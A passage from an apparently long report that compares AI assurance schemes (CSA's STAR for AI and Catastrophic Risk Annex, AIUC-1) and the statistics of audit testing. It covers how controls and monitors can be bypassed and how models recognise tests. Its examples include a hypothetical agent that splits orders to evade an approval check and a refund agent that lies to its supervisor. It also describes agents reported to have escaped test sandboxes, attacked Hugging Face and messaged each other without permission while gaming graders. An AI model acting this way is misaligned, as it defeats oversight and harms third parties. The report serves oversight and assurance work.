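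Companies can now reach Level 2 in several ways. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes one route through ISO/IEC 27001, for companies without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and another for companies whose customers expect a SOC 2 report. All the routes use the matrix, but they start from different audits. A company on the ISO/IEC 27001 route has a management system for information security but may not have one for AI. Because the Level 2 label is the same for every route, a buyer who cares about effects on society should check which one a supplier took.

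STAR for AI gives auditors more specific controls to cite than ISO/IEC 42001 does alone. For example, an auditor who finds no limits on an agent can cite a control about agents, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 the company might never have put the risk in its register. The company still selects the controls that apply to its role and systems and sets the limits itself.

On the coverage scale, Level 2 certification scores "partly, partly, no, partly" for misalignment and "no, partly, no, partly" for catastrophic misuse. The matrix covers human oversight and unwanted behaviour but doesn't mention systems that pursue their own aims. Both third answers are "no" because the audit steps rely on the company's records and its own red-team exercises. A certifier can withhold the certificate if a control is missing, but a model could behave badly without triggering that consequence. Level 1 would score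 lower because it involves no auditor who could withhold certification.

### What CSA plans for the Catastrophic Risk Annex

CSA announced the Catastrophic Risk Annex on 29 April 2026 as an extension of the matrix and of STAR for AI. The project belongs to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit CSA launched for AI security and safety. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds long-term AI safety work, supports the project, according to CSA's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. The project's page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, calls Coefficient Giving the founding benefactor and describes the research as independent and non-commercial.

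The scenarios in the announcement involve loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour, and other consequences that are large-scale, irreversible and society-wide. CSA sets no threshold for deaths or damage. The emphasis is on loss of control. CSA's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), a fuller account from the same day, lists misuse with bias and data leakage among the "familiar AI risks" that organisations already manage. None of CSA's announcements about the Annex mentions biological or chemical weapons. The Annex could therefore cover loss of control but not catastrophic misuse, the reverse of NIST's AI 800-1, which addresses such misuse in detail and excludes models that act unprompted. CSA may still add weapons, particularly as the Annex's authors include national-security specialists.

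CSA intends the annex to identify the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risk, add new ones where there are critical gaps, and define the evidence and tests that an independent assessor would use. The new controls would be grouped into families such as autonomy limits, tool governance and containment.

CSA hasn't yet explained these terms, but an agent that helps to run a regional electricity network gives an idea of what they probably mean:

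- Autonomy limits would determine which decisions the agent may make alone. It might be free to shift small loads between lines but need an engineer's approval to disconnect a substation.
- Tool governance would determine which software it can use and with what powers. It might read every sensor but send commands only through a program that rejects settings outside a safe range.
- Containment would limit the damage if it exceeded its authority. The operator might run it on an isolated network, with a way to cut its connection and restore the previous settings.

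The examples of evidence are runtime logs, the output of red-team exercises, and incident drills. These are better than policy documents because a company cannot easily produce them the week before an audit. At the electricity company, the logs would record each command that the program rejected, and a drill would show how long the night shift took to disconnect the agent. However, logs contain only what somebody decided to record.

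CSA also plans validation protocols so that different assessors test the controls consistently. The protocols would cover resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and escalation, the enforcement of tool restrictions, and the reliability of rollback and containment. CSA does not define escalation, which in security usually means gaining more access or authority than one was given.

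An Expert Group of AI safety, cybersecurity and national-security professionals is supposed to draft and stress-test the controls. The project's co-leads are Daniele Catteddu, CSA's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer. Membership in the group is open to qualified experts and to members of the foundation's Executive Advisory Committee. Another CSAI project, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, is a stakeholder.

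This mixture could supply the expertise on misalignment that security working groups lack. An AI safety researcher might ask whether an agent could behave well only until it had more access, and a security engineer could judge whether an auditor could check the proposed control. CSA's project page does not list the members, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much influence each discipline has.

### Two versions of the schedule

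The project started in June 2026, and CSA has consistently given December 2027 as the end date, but its descriptions of the stages in between differ. In April it announced four phases with dates. By the end of July the project page had a looser timeline, and in August CSA (2026) described three phases without dates.

| Work | April 2026 plan | Project page, July 2026 | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
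| Writing the controls | June to September 2026 | 2026 to 2027 | First phase |
| Convening the Expert Group | Not a separate phase | June 2026 | Second phase |
| Writing the test protocols | October to December 2026 | Not a separate stage | Not a separate phase |
| Pilot audits | January to June 2027 | 2027 | Third phase |
| Registry entries, benchmarks and a public report | July to December 2027 | Not listed | Not listed |

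Some of these differences may only reflect a press office simplifying the plan. The August order is odd in any case, because it puts the experts who will develop the controls after the phase in which the controls are developed, and according to the project page the group had already met its June date. Two of the differences could matter more. CSA now appears to be allowing until some time in 2027 to write controls it first scheduled for September 2026. The later descriptions also omit the registry entries and the public comparison between organisations, which are the parts of the April plan most likely to put pressure on a company with weak controls. CSA hasn't said it has dropped them.

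No control text from the Annex appears to be public as of early December 2026. In May, Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance* (2026) noted that CSA's announcement contained none. On 4 December, CSA's website still linked to the Annex as a project of the foundation and to version 1.1 as the current matrix. A company certified under STAR for AI today has therefore not been assessed against any control from the Annex. The work may still be on schedule, because the April plan gave dates for writing the controls but did not promise to publish them immediately, and the Expert Group may have an unpublished draft.

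### Testing the barriers or the system

CSA gives four examples of what the Annex would test:

- that nobody and nothing can bypass the controls that keep a human in the loop
- that action gating, which holds an action until it passes a check, prevents unsafe escalation
- that kill switches and rollback work under pressure
- that monitoring can detect emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed or expected

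The first three are tests of barriers around the system. The fourth comes closer to misalignment, because emergent behaviour could include an agent pursuing its own aim. Even there, CSA proposes to validate the software that detects the behaviour. An assessor might give that software a recorded example of an agent hiding its actions and check whether it raises an alarm. This would not show how often the company's own agent hides its actions.

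The planned jailbreak protocol is the closest CSA comes to testing a model's own behavior. But a jailbreak requires a person to write it, or at least some hostile text, so the results would mainly concern misuse and attacks. The published plan includes no test in which an assessor gives a system ordinary work and counts the harmful actions it starts unprompted. As announced, the Annex would therefore address the consequences of misalignment but not measure how often it occurs.

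CSA prefers this approach because it wants controls that professionals can "test, validate, and independently audit". It argues that many existing controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a system behaves while running, and too narrow to address systemic failures. It therefore focuses on what assessors can test in real environments, or "in production" in the press release's words.

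The electricity company example shows why that is sensible. According to its written procedure, the kill switch disconnects the agent within five seconds, but in the live system the agent may have started a long task on a second server, using credentials that remain valid for an hour. An assessor would not find this by reading the procedure, and might not find it by testing a clean copy of the system in a laboratory. They probably would find it by pulling the switch during a planned drill and then watching the network for an hour.

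As with the block on outgoing email, an assessor can also test barriers without knowing why the agent might act. The electricity company can adopt its approval rule without taking a side in the disagreement about how likely training is to give an agent a bad objective.

Assessors will find it difficult to decide how hard to try to get past a barrier. "Cannot be bypassed" means only that a particular tester failed to bypass it in the time available. A human tester might try twenty routes to an unapproved disconnection and find them all blocked, but a more capable agent could try thousands, or combine three harmless commands in a way the tester never considered. One remedy is to instruct the model itself to get past the barrier in a replica of the network, and to repeat the test whenever the company installs a stronger model. Without a rule requiring this, an Annex result could be out of date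 long before the next yearly audit.

An agent might also get the engineer to approve the disconnection by giving a misleading explanation, without having to bypass the barrier. OWASP lists this problem under human-agent trust. To catch it, the assessor would also have to test the engineer's judgement, for example by mixing bad requests with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones the engineer approves.

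Testing in production has its own limits. No assessor should let an agent attempt to cause a real blackout to see whether containment holds, so the most severe scenarios will need replicas or simulations. "Production" also suggests systems already released to customers, but some of the risk arises earlier, during the training and testing that NIST's October 2026 incident practices address. CSA plans pilots with AI laboratories that could cover the laboratories' internal systems, but it hasn't said whether they will.

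### What the pilot audits can settle

Under the April plan, CSA will run pilot assessments with AI laboratories, enterprises and cloud providers, train assessors to evaluate agents, and produce reference implementations that other companies can reuse. Organisations can already express interest in taking part. CSA says the pilots should prove the controls "auditable and meaningful", which are separate claims that need different evidence.

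A pilot can show fairly directly whether a control is auditable. CSA could send two teams of assessors to the same company, a week apart, and compare their findings. If one team finds the agent's autonomy limits adequate and the other does not, the control's wording needs work. The pilots would also reveal practical problems, such as a lab refusing to share its runtime logs because they contain customers' data.

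CSA will find it harder to establish whether a control is meaningful, because a catastrophe is very unlikely during a six-month pilot whether or not the control works. CSA could get indirect evidence by weakening a safeguard in a replica and checking whether the assessors notice. It could also compare the pilot companies' results with their records of smaller incidents. Companies that volunteer are likely to be better prepared than most, so a high pass rate among them would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

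CSA also has not said in its announcements how the Annex will fit into certification. It could become a requirement of Level 2 for developers of the most capable models, or an optional addition to a company's registry entry. An optional annex would still help buyers who know to look for it, but a developer with poor containment could decline the assessment, keep its Level 2 certificate, and appear in the same registry as a competitor that had passed.

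## AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Unlike the Cloud Security Alliance's current certificates, it has a requirement on catastrophic misuse. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also tests the agents, issues the certificates, and has a business insuring agents that pass. A company that sells customer-service agents can therefore show buyers a certificate and get a policy that pays out if an agent makes a costly mistake.

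*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist was one of Anthropic's first employees, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, an AI safety research organisation.

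### From requirements to certificate

In July 2026, AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the text of the standard's 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
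| Security | 10 | Prevent unauthorised actions by the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and have a plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons |

LatticeFlow AI's catalogue entry *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 requirements in the January version. The two additions concern leaked passwords and other secrets, and security flaws in code that agents write. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, AIUC also merged two older requirements into others.

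Each requirement lists controls under the headings "should" and "may". Companies can add the "may" controls as supplements. Some requirements are themselves optional, and others apply only to certain kinds of agent.

AIUC's comments give the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The vendor first identifies the agent it wants to certify. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC then checks which payment tools the agent can use, what transaction limits apply, and whether records of its tool calls exist. Separately, testers try to get the agent to exceed those limits. AIUC reviews the material and decides whether to issue the certificate. The audit is repeated every year, and the technical tests at least every three months.

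AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 adversarial simulations modelled on documented AI failures. According to TecnoAndroid, AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. The standard's requirements and controls set no pass mark, so a buyer can learn little from the number of simulations alone.

Even so, AIUC's testers would try to get an improper refund from the agent itself, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could accept a sound procedure for approving refunds.

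### Catastrophic misuse in the Society domain

The Society domain consists of F001, on preventing cyber misuse, and F002, on preventing catastrophic misuse involving CBRN weapons. Both concern people who misuse an agent, so they would not cover an agent that ordered a restricted pathogen on its own initiative.

The wording of F002 is weaker than its title. Under it, companies are to "implement or document guardrails". The only control listed under "should" is the results of the foundation model developer's own testing for CBRN capabilities and mitigations. Monitoring the agent's conversations for signs of weapons development is listed under "may". F001 follows the same pattern for offensive cyber capabilities.

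A firm might use a large AI developer's model to build an agent that answers technical questions for a laboratory supplier. The firm could comply with F002 as written by putting the developer's published test results in its evidence folder, without adding a filter or testing the agent with any dangerous requests.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about certifications for years, similarly concludes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society domains, and so advises buyers to review the specific testing behind those domains. LatticeFlow AI paraphrases F002 as asking for guardrails that are "implemented and documented", so a buyer who read only that summary would expect a working safeguard. AIUC does not seem to have weakened the text in July, since CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*,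 which describes an earlier version, also has "or" where LatticeFlow AI has "and".

AIUC keeps the list of mandatory requirements in an online registry. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC describes five requirements as optional but doesn't give the status of F001 or F002. Whether they are mandatory makes little difference to the second test on the coverage scale. Even if F002 is mandatory, a company can meet it with another company's paperwork, so the rating is "partly".

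Relying on the model developer makes sense. A twenty-person firm has no biologists and no safe way to test whether its agent could help someone grow a pathogen. The developer has specialists, access to the model before release, and results that apply to thousands of products. Requiring every vendor to repeat that work would be expensive and might spread dangerous knowledge.

But the vendor can change the system after those tests. It might retrain the model on chemistry papers, or give the agent a tool that places orders with suppliers. AIUC itself argues, in comments advising banks, that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. Yet F002 accepts such an assessment and does not specify how good the results have to be.

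None of the standard's quarterly tests is specific to the Society domain. C012 calls for outside experts to test the agent against the risks in the vendor's own risk taxonomy, so a vendor could close part of this gap by including weapons in that taxonomy, or avoid a weapons test by leaving them out. AIUC describes its simulations as spanning "societal impact" but does not say in the same announcement whether any involve CBRN weapons.

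### Misaligned behaviour under other names

No requirement in AIUC-1 names misalignment or loss of control. Several still apply to an agent that does something harmful without an attacker's help.

Take an airline's refund agent that the vendor has trained to finish calls quickly. The agent discovers that customers hang up happily after a refund, so it starts to approve refunds that the airline's rules forbid. Three of the standard's requirements bear on this directly:

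- B006 asks for safeguards against actions beyond the agent's intended scope and privileges. The vendor should restrict the services the agent can reach and set alerts for attempts to go further.
- D003 concerns tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. The vendor should check each call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log them.
- D004 brings in outside experts at least every three months to test whether the agent's tool calls exceed its authority.

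The transaction cap would limit the airline's losses whatever the agent's reason for approving the refunds. D004 also improves on the certificates described earlier, because an outsider has to examine what the agent does with its tools.

In AIUC's example, however, the testers attempt unauthorised actions. This would not reveal how often the agent offers improper refunds to customers who never asked for them. D004's wording allows a test on routine calls but doesn't require one. The standard comes closer to testing for this kind of failure with hallucinations, which usually happen without an attacker. Outside experts must also test for those every quarter.

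C003 lists deception as a harmful output, alongside angry responses, offensive content and bias, and recommends content filtering as the safeguard. Filtering can catch a false statement with suspicious wording, such as a promise that an investment cannot lose money. It works badly when an agent tells its supervisor "I have stopped issuing refunds" but keeps issuing them, because the wording is ordinary. Someone has to check the payment records to catch that lie.

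Logs are therefore the better defence. AIUC sensibly told the Financial Stability Board that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect what the model did, and that overseers should rely on records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. Under E015, the standard's logging requirement, vendors should log inputs, processing steps and outputs. It is optional to record the full chain of an agent's actions, including work it delegates to other agents, or to make the logs tamper-evident.

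Human intervention is optional as well. Vendors need not select C009, which covers ways to pause, stop or redirect an agent, or C007, which covers flagging risky outputs for people to review. D003 lists human approval of sensitive tool calls as something a vendor "may" include. Yet in the same document AIUC recommends that financial institutions be able to pause an agent or move it to a safe state, and that they test whether the intervention works, which is more than the AIUC-1 certificate requires.

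AIUC-1's largest omission is that it doesn't call for vendors to obtain the model developer's test results on deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown, although it does for weapons and cyberattacks. The required checks on model suppliers cover data handling, personal information, security and compliance. AIUC could fill the gap by adding a third requirement to the Society domain, worded like F002. It would have the same weakness of relying on the developer, but buyers would at least learn whether anybody had tested the model for these behaviours.

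### AIUC-1 beside three other schemes

A buyer comparing agent vendors will probably also come across ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and STAR for AI. The last two rows list, in order, the answers to the four tests on the coverage scale.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI, Level 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Management system | An organisation's own practice | Management system or service, plus AI controls | A named agent |
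| Who vouches for the auditor | Accreditation bodies | Nobody; no certificate | Depends on the route | AIUC |
| Outside tests of behaviour | Not required | Not required | Not required | At least every three months |
| Link to insurance | None | None | None | Certification can open cover |
| Catastrophic misuse | No, partly, no, partly | Partly, partly, no, no | No, partly, no, partly | Yes, partly, partly, partly |
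| Misalignment | No, partly, no, partly | Partly, partly, no, no | Partly, partly, no, partly | Partly, partly, partly, partly |

The third answer for AIUC-1 is generous on catastrophic misuse, because there is an outside test only if the vendor lists weapons as a risk or AIUC includes them in its simulations. The quarterly tests of tool calls better justify that answer for misalignment. AIUC can refuse a certificate, and a vendor without one loses access to the linked insurance, but the text does not specify which test results would lead to either outcome.

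These schemes can complement one another. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report before its agents were certified against AIUC-1. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both.

### Zeltser's objections to the governance of AIUC-1

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, but he has doubts about who decides what the test covers and who profits from the result.

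Zeltser's first doubt is about scope. He says AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. A vendor could certify an agent that only answers questions about delivery times and leave out a newer one, sold under the same brand, that can change customers' orders. Zeltser tells buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

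AIUC's comments to the Financial Stability Board partly address this. AIUC proposes definitions of an agent and of the larger system around it, and recommends that assessments list the tools, permissions and model versions they covered. It also says that a supplier's certificate cannot replace a review of how the customer has set up the agent. This is good advice, but the buyer still has to discover any mismatch between the certified agent and the one on sale.

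The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser points out that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC's division of labour offers some protection, because a lenient auditor might overlook a poor policy but would not be running the technical evaluations. When Schellman became the first authorised auditor, it announced that it would collect evidence and write the report, while AIUC would run the evaluations and issue the certificate (Schellman, 2026).

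That protection depends on AIUC, and Zeltser's most serious objection is to how many roles AIUC holds. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If too many vendors fail, AIUC has fewer certificates to issue and fewer agents to insure. It could make the tests easier in response, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

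Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often inflated. The comparison fits the certificate fees but fits the insurance less well, because a rating agency did not have to pay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

AIUC acknowledged part of the problem to the Financial Stability Board. It disclosed that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and it warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It also wrote that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. Two months earlier, in Fieldguide's announcement, Dattani had said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". AIUC's statement to the Board is more careful and is the better guide for buyers.

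In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, partnered with AIUC on a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The institute's involvement gives AIUC-1 the outside authority that Zeltser had found missing. But it does not by itself separate the testing from the insurance, and "business risk" is a narrower subject than harm to society.

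### When an insurer has a reason to be strict

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders answer the conflict-of-interest charge by arguing that if AIUC certifies unsafe agents, their failures will lead to insurance claims and AIUC will lose money. AIUC therefore has a financial incentive to test honestly, which an ordinary certifier lacks.

The argument works well for frequent, moderate losses, such as improper refunds and false answers to customers. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover each of 100 agents, and expects to pay $3 million in claims from the $5 million in premiums. If lax testing doubles the claims to $6 million, the insurer loses $1 million before paying its staff. It would notice within a year or two and tighten the tests.

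How strongly this applies to AIUC depends on who pays the claims. In February 2026, when the voice-AI company ElevenLabs got the first policy backed by AIUC-1, AIUC said "leading insurers" were offering the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, they have most of the incentive to be strict. AIUC would still suffer if they lost faith in its certificates, but more slowly and less severely than if it paid the claims itself.

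The incentive is even weaker for catastrophic losses, because insurance policies cap what the insurer pays. Suppose each of the 100 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion, and each policy pays at most $10 million. The expected cost to society is $1 million per agent per year, while the insurer's expected payout is $1,000. A test that halved the risk would save society $500,000 per agent and the insurer $500. If the test cost $2,000 per agent, the insurer would have no financial reason to run it.

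The insurer might also not recognise the risk. It learns about bad refunds from the claims it pays, but it could certify agents for twenty years without a claim for a biological attack or a loss of control, and that absence of claims wouldn't show whether its tests were good.

### Losses too large for ordinary insurance

People at AIUC have argued that ordinary insurance will not be enough for the worst cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plan for insuring AI agents, covering standards, pricing, incident data and claims. Trout and three other authors, including Kvist and Dattani, work for AIUC. Several more work for insurers or brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, and others are from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic. The listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

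That interest is relevant to some of the paper's recommendations, because AIUC would gain if insurers chose AIUC-1. The paper advises insurers to consider which standards a customer has been audited against, and suggests that reinsurers, who insure the insurers, might encourage them to make certain standards a minimum condition for cover. The supporting argument is still reasonable. The length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to the paper, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones and insurers need results from current tests.

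Insurers could also face many claims at once. The paper reports that three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 percent of deployments. A flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of agents to fail in the same week, whereas a house fire in one city does not make one in another more likely. In the example above, 100 simultaneous claims at the policy limit would cost the insurer $1 billion, 200 times the premiums it collects in a year.

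Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude risks of this kind that they cannot currently insure, such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. The exclusion would protect insurers from bankruptcy, but it would also remove much of their reason to care about misalignment. If a model caused damage because of a dangerous tendency it acquired in training, the insurer could classify the damage as an upstream failure and pay nothing. The insurer would then have a reason to care about the vendor's permissions and transaction limits, but not about the model itself.

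For CBRN attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control, the paper calls for purpose-built institutions. It suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops as possible elements. The developers would jointly own the mutual insurer and pay for one another's accidents. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens, which spreads the cost beyond the insurance industry. A government backstop would pay for losses above what private insurers could bear.

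This part of the paper deserves more trust than the advice on standards, because a company that sells insurance for AI agents gains little by admitting that its product cannot cover the worst harms. But the proposals mostly concern paying for damage, and money is of limited use after an irreversible loss of control. The mutual may be the best proposal for prevention, because a developer that had to pay for a rival's disaster would want to see the rival's safety tests before the model's release and would have the staff to judge them.

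## What an audit or a test can show about alignment

AIUC-1's quarterly tests produce evidence about what an agent does, whereas most other certificates are based on a company's documents and records. A buyer can trust either kind of evidence and still learn little about alignment. How much the buyer learns depends largely on which systems the auditor examined, how many records or trials there were, and whether the agent behaved as it would in actual use.

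### From the scope statement to the sample

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders stock for pharmacies. A pharmacist must approve any order of more than 100 boxes before it goes out, and the company hires an accountant to examine this rule for a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The company, not the accountant, describes the system. In ANS's report, the company is also responsible for identifying the risks and selecting the criteria. A SOC 2 examination generally covers a system that provides services to customers, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. The pharmacy company would therefore describe the agent it sells and probably leave out a more powerful version that its engineers are testing internally. Accountants also offer SOC for Cybersecurity examinations, which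 generally cover a whole organisation, though a company may narrow the scope. Schellman, which audits companies for ISO certificates, finds that organisations seeking them also usually set the scope around customer-facing systems, because customers ask for the certificate.

The examination can also leave out parts of the product. ANS uses Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its auditor evaluated neither Microsoft's controls nor those that ANS's customers have to operate. If the pharmacy company rents its model from a large AI developer and excludes the developer's controls in the same way, the accountant will examine the software around the model but not the developer's work on the model.

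The accountant then checks that the control exists and would work as designed, for example by reading the rule and finding the setting that holds large orders. To check that it worked all year, the accountant samples large orders and looks for a pharmacist's approval timestamped before each one.

Sampling is good at finding controls that fail often, but it can miss rare failures. If the approval software stopped working on five days of the year and the accountant checked 25 days at random, the sample would have about a 70 percent chance of missing all five.

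Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that an agent can avoid the approval requirement. Suppose the agent learned during training that small orders arrive sooner, and it starts splitting orders for 450 boxes into five orders of 90. Every large order in the sample would still have its approval, because the split orders are too small to need it. ANS's auditor lists "the circumvention of controls" among the inherent limitations of internal control, and warns that conclusions may not hold in future because conditions can change. For an AI agent, a single model update could be such a change.

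An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could miss the split orders in the same way. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers, provides for special audits and for reducing a certificate's scope (ISO/IEC, 2025), so a certifier that heard about the split orders could respond. But somebody has to notice them first, which a tester could do by giving the agent several thousand stock shortages and watching how it fills them.

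### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the tester runs 5,000 shortages, about as many trials as AIUC describes for AIUC-1, and the agent never splits an order. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

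(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

If an agent completes 5,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.06 percent, or 600 failures in a million actions if each trial represents one action. The true rate may be zero, but an agent that failed 600 times in a million would still get through the whole test without a failure about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million trials without a failure.

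Whether 0.06 percent is good enough depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use scores from performance tests to set prices. If each split order costs $100, the bound limits the expected loss to $60,000 per million orders, and an insurer could set a price based on that. If one failure could cost $1 billion, the same bound allows an expected loss of $600,000 for every action the agent takes. A test of this size, even with no failures, would hardly help anyone decide whether to run such an agent.

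### Why real trials count for less

Testers usually spread their trials over many kinds of failure. If 5,000 trials cover 50 kinds equally, each kind gets 100 trials and the bound for each is 3 percent. A buyer worried about a particular failure should therefore ask how many trials tested for it and ignore the total.

The trials may not be independent either. A testing team might write 50 scenarios and have software reword each one 100 times. If the agent responds the same way to every rewording, the team has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6 percent. The right bound is probably between 0.06 and 6 percent.

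The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. If the tester tried the pharmacy agent only on mild shortages, the result would give no upper limit on how often it fails during a flu epidemic, when every branch is short of the same drug. The agent may also change after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same model but changes the instructions, filters, tools or memory around it. They recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

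### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. In one experimental training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to take covert actions, so a model may do well on a test partly because it recognises the test.

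If the model recognised every kind of scenario as a test equally often, discarding the 20.6 percent of trials it recognised would leave 3,970 of the 5,000 and raise the bound only from 0.06 to about 0.076 percent. But a model will probably find it easiest to recognise the most dramatic scenarios, such as an unguarded chance to copy itself to another server, and those are the trials where the tester most needs a reliable result. The measured recognition rate may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

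The problem remained in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, coordinated by Casper and Mindermann (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes AI behaviours that undermine control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and gives evaluation awareness as an example. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. An auditor who relies on such a system's output would have the same difficulty.

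Knowing it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. In the same month, OpenAI agents attacked another company while reasoning explicitly about how to pass their evaluation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation into break-ins by its AI agents. The company was testing the cyber abilities of several models in environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running these models escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

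Nobody had told the models to attack anyone. They were mainly looking for answers to their test tasks, and many continued after finding one, on the wrong assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, so this was misalignment rather than misuse.

The agents also shared discoveries through unauthorised messages, so one agent's success could help all the others. Finding no failures among 5,000 agents working alone would not have shown how often agents that share discoveries would fail, because the rule of three assumes that trials do not affect each other.

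The behaviour depended heavily on the tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An evaluation of only solvable tasks would probably have put much less pressure on the agents to cheat.

The behavior also depended on the setting. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Suppose the rate was 1 in 100 in the research setting and 1 in 10,000 in the product. A tester running 300 trials would expect about three failures in the research setting but would have a 97 percent chance of seeing none in the product, so even an honest test of the product would probably miss the behavior.

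OpenAI already had a control that could have helped. Software monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If an auditor had asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents, the company could truthfully have said yes and produced plenty of records.

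In late May, an internal OpenAI team also noticed an agent sending unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

### Which certificates OpenAI held

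OpenAI had several certificates and reports at the time. It describes their scope on its pages *Trust Portal*, *Security & privacy* and *Product compliance status* (2026). The last page dates from a week after the company disclosed its role in the attack.

| Document | Scope, as OpenAI describes it | Internal research systems |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The API and ChatGPT business products, from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Not listed |
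| ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 certificates | Management systems supporting the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu; the product list adds others, such as Codex | Not listed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | "consumer and business AI products and models", as a producer and provider of AI | Unclear |
| Cloud Security Alliance STAR Level 1 | The API and ChatGPT business products, by self-assessment | Not listed |

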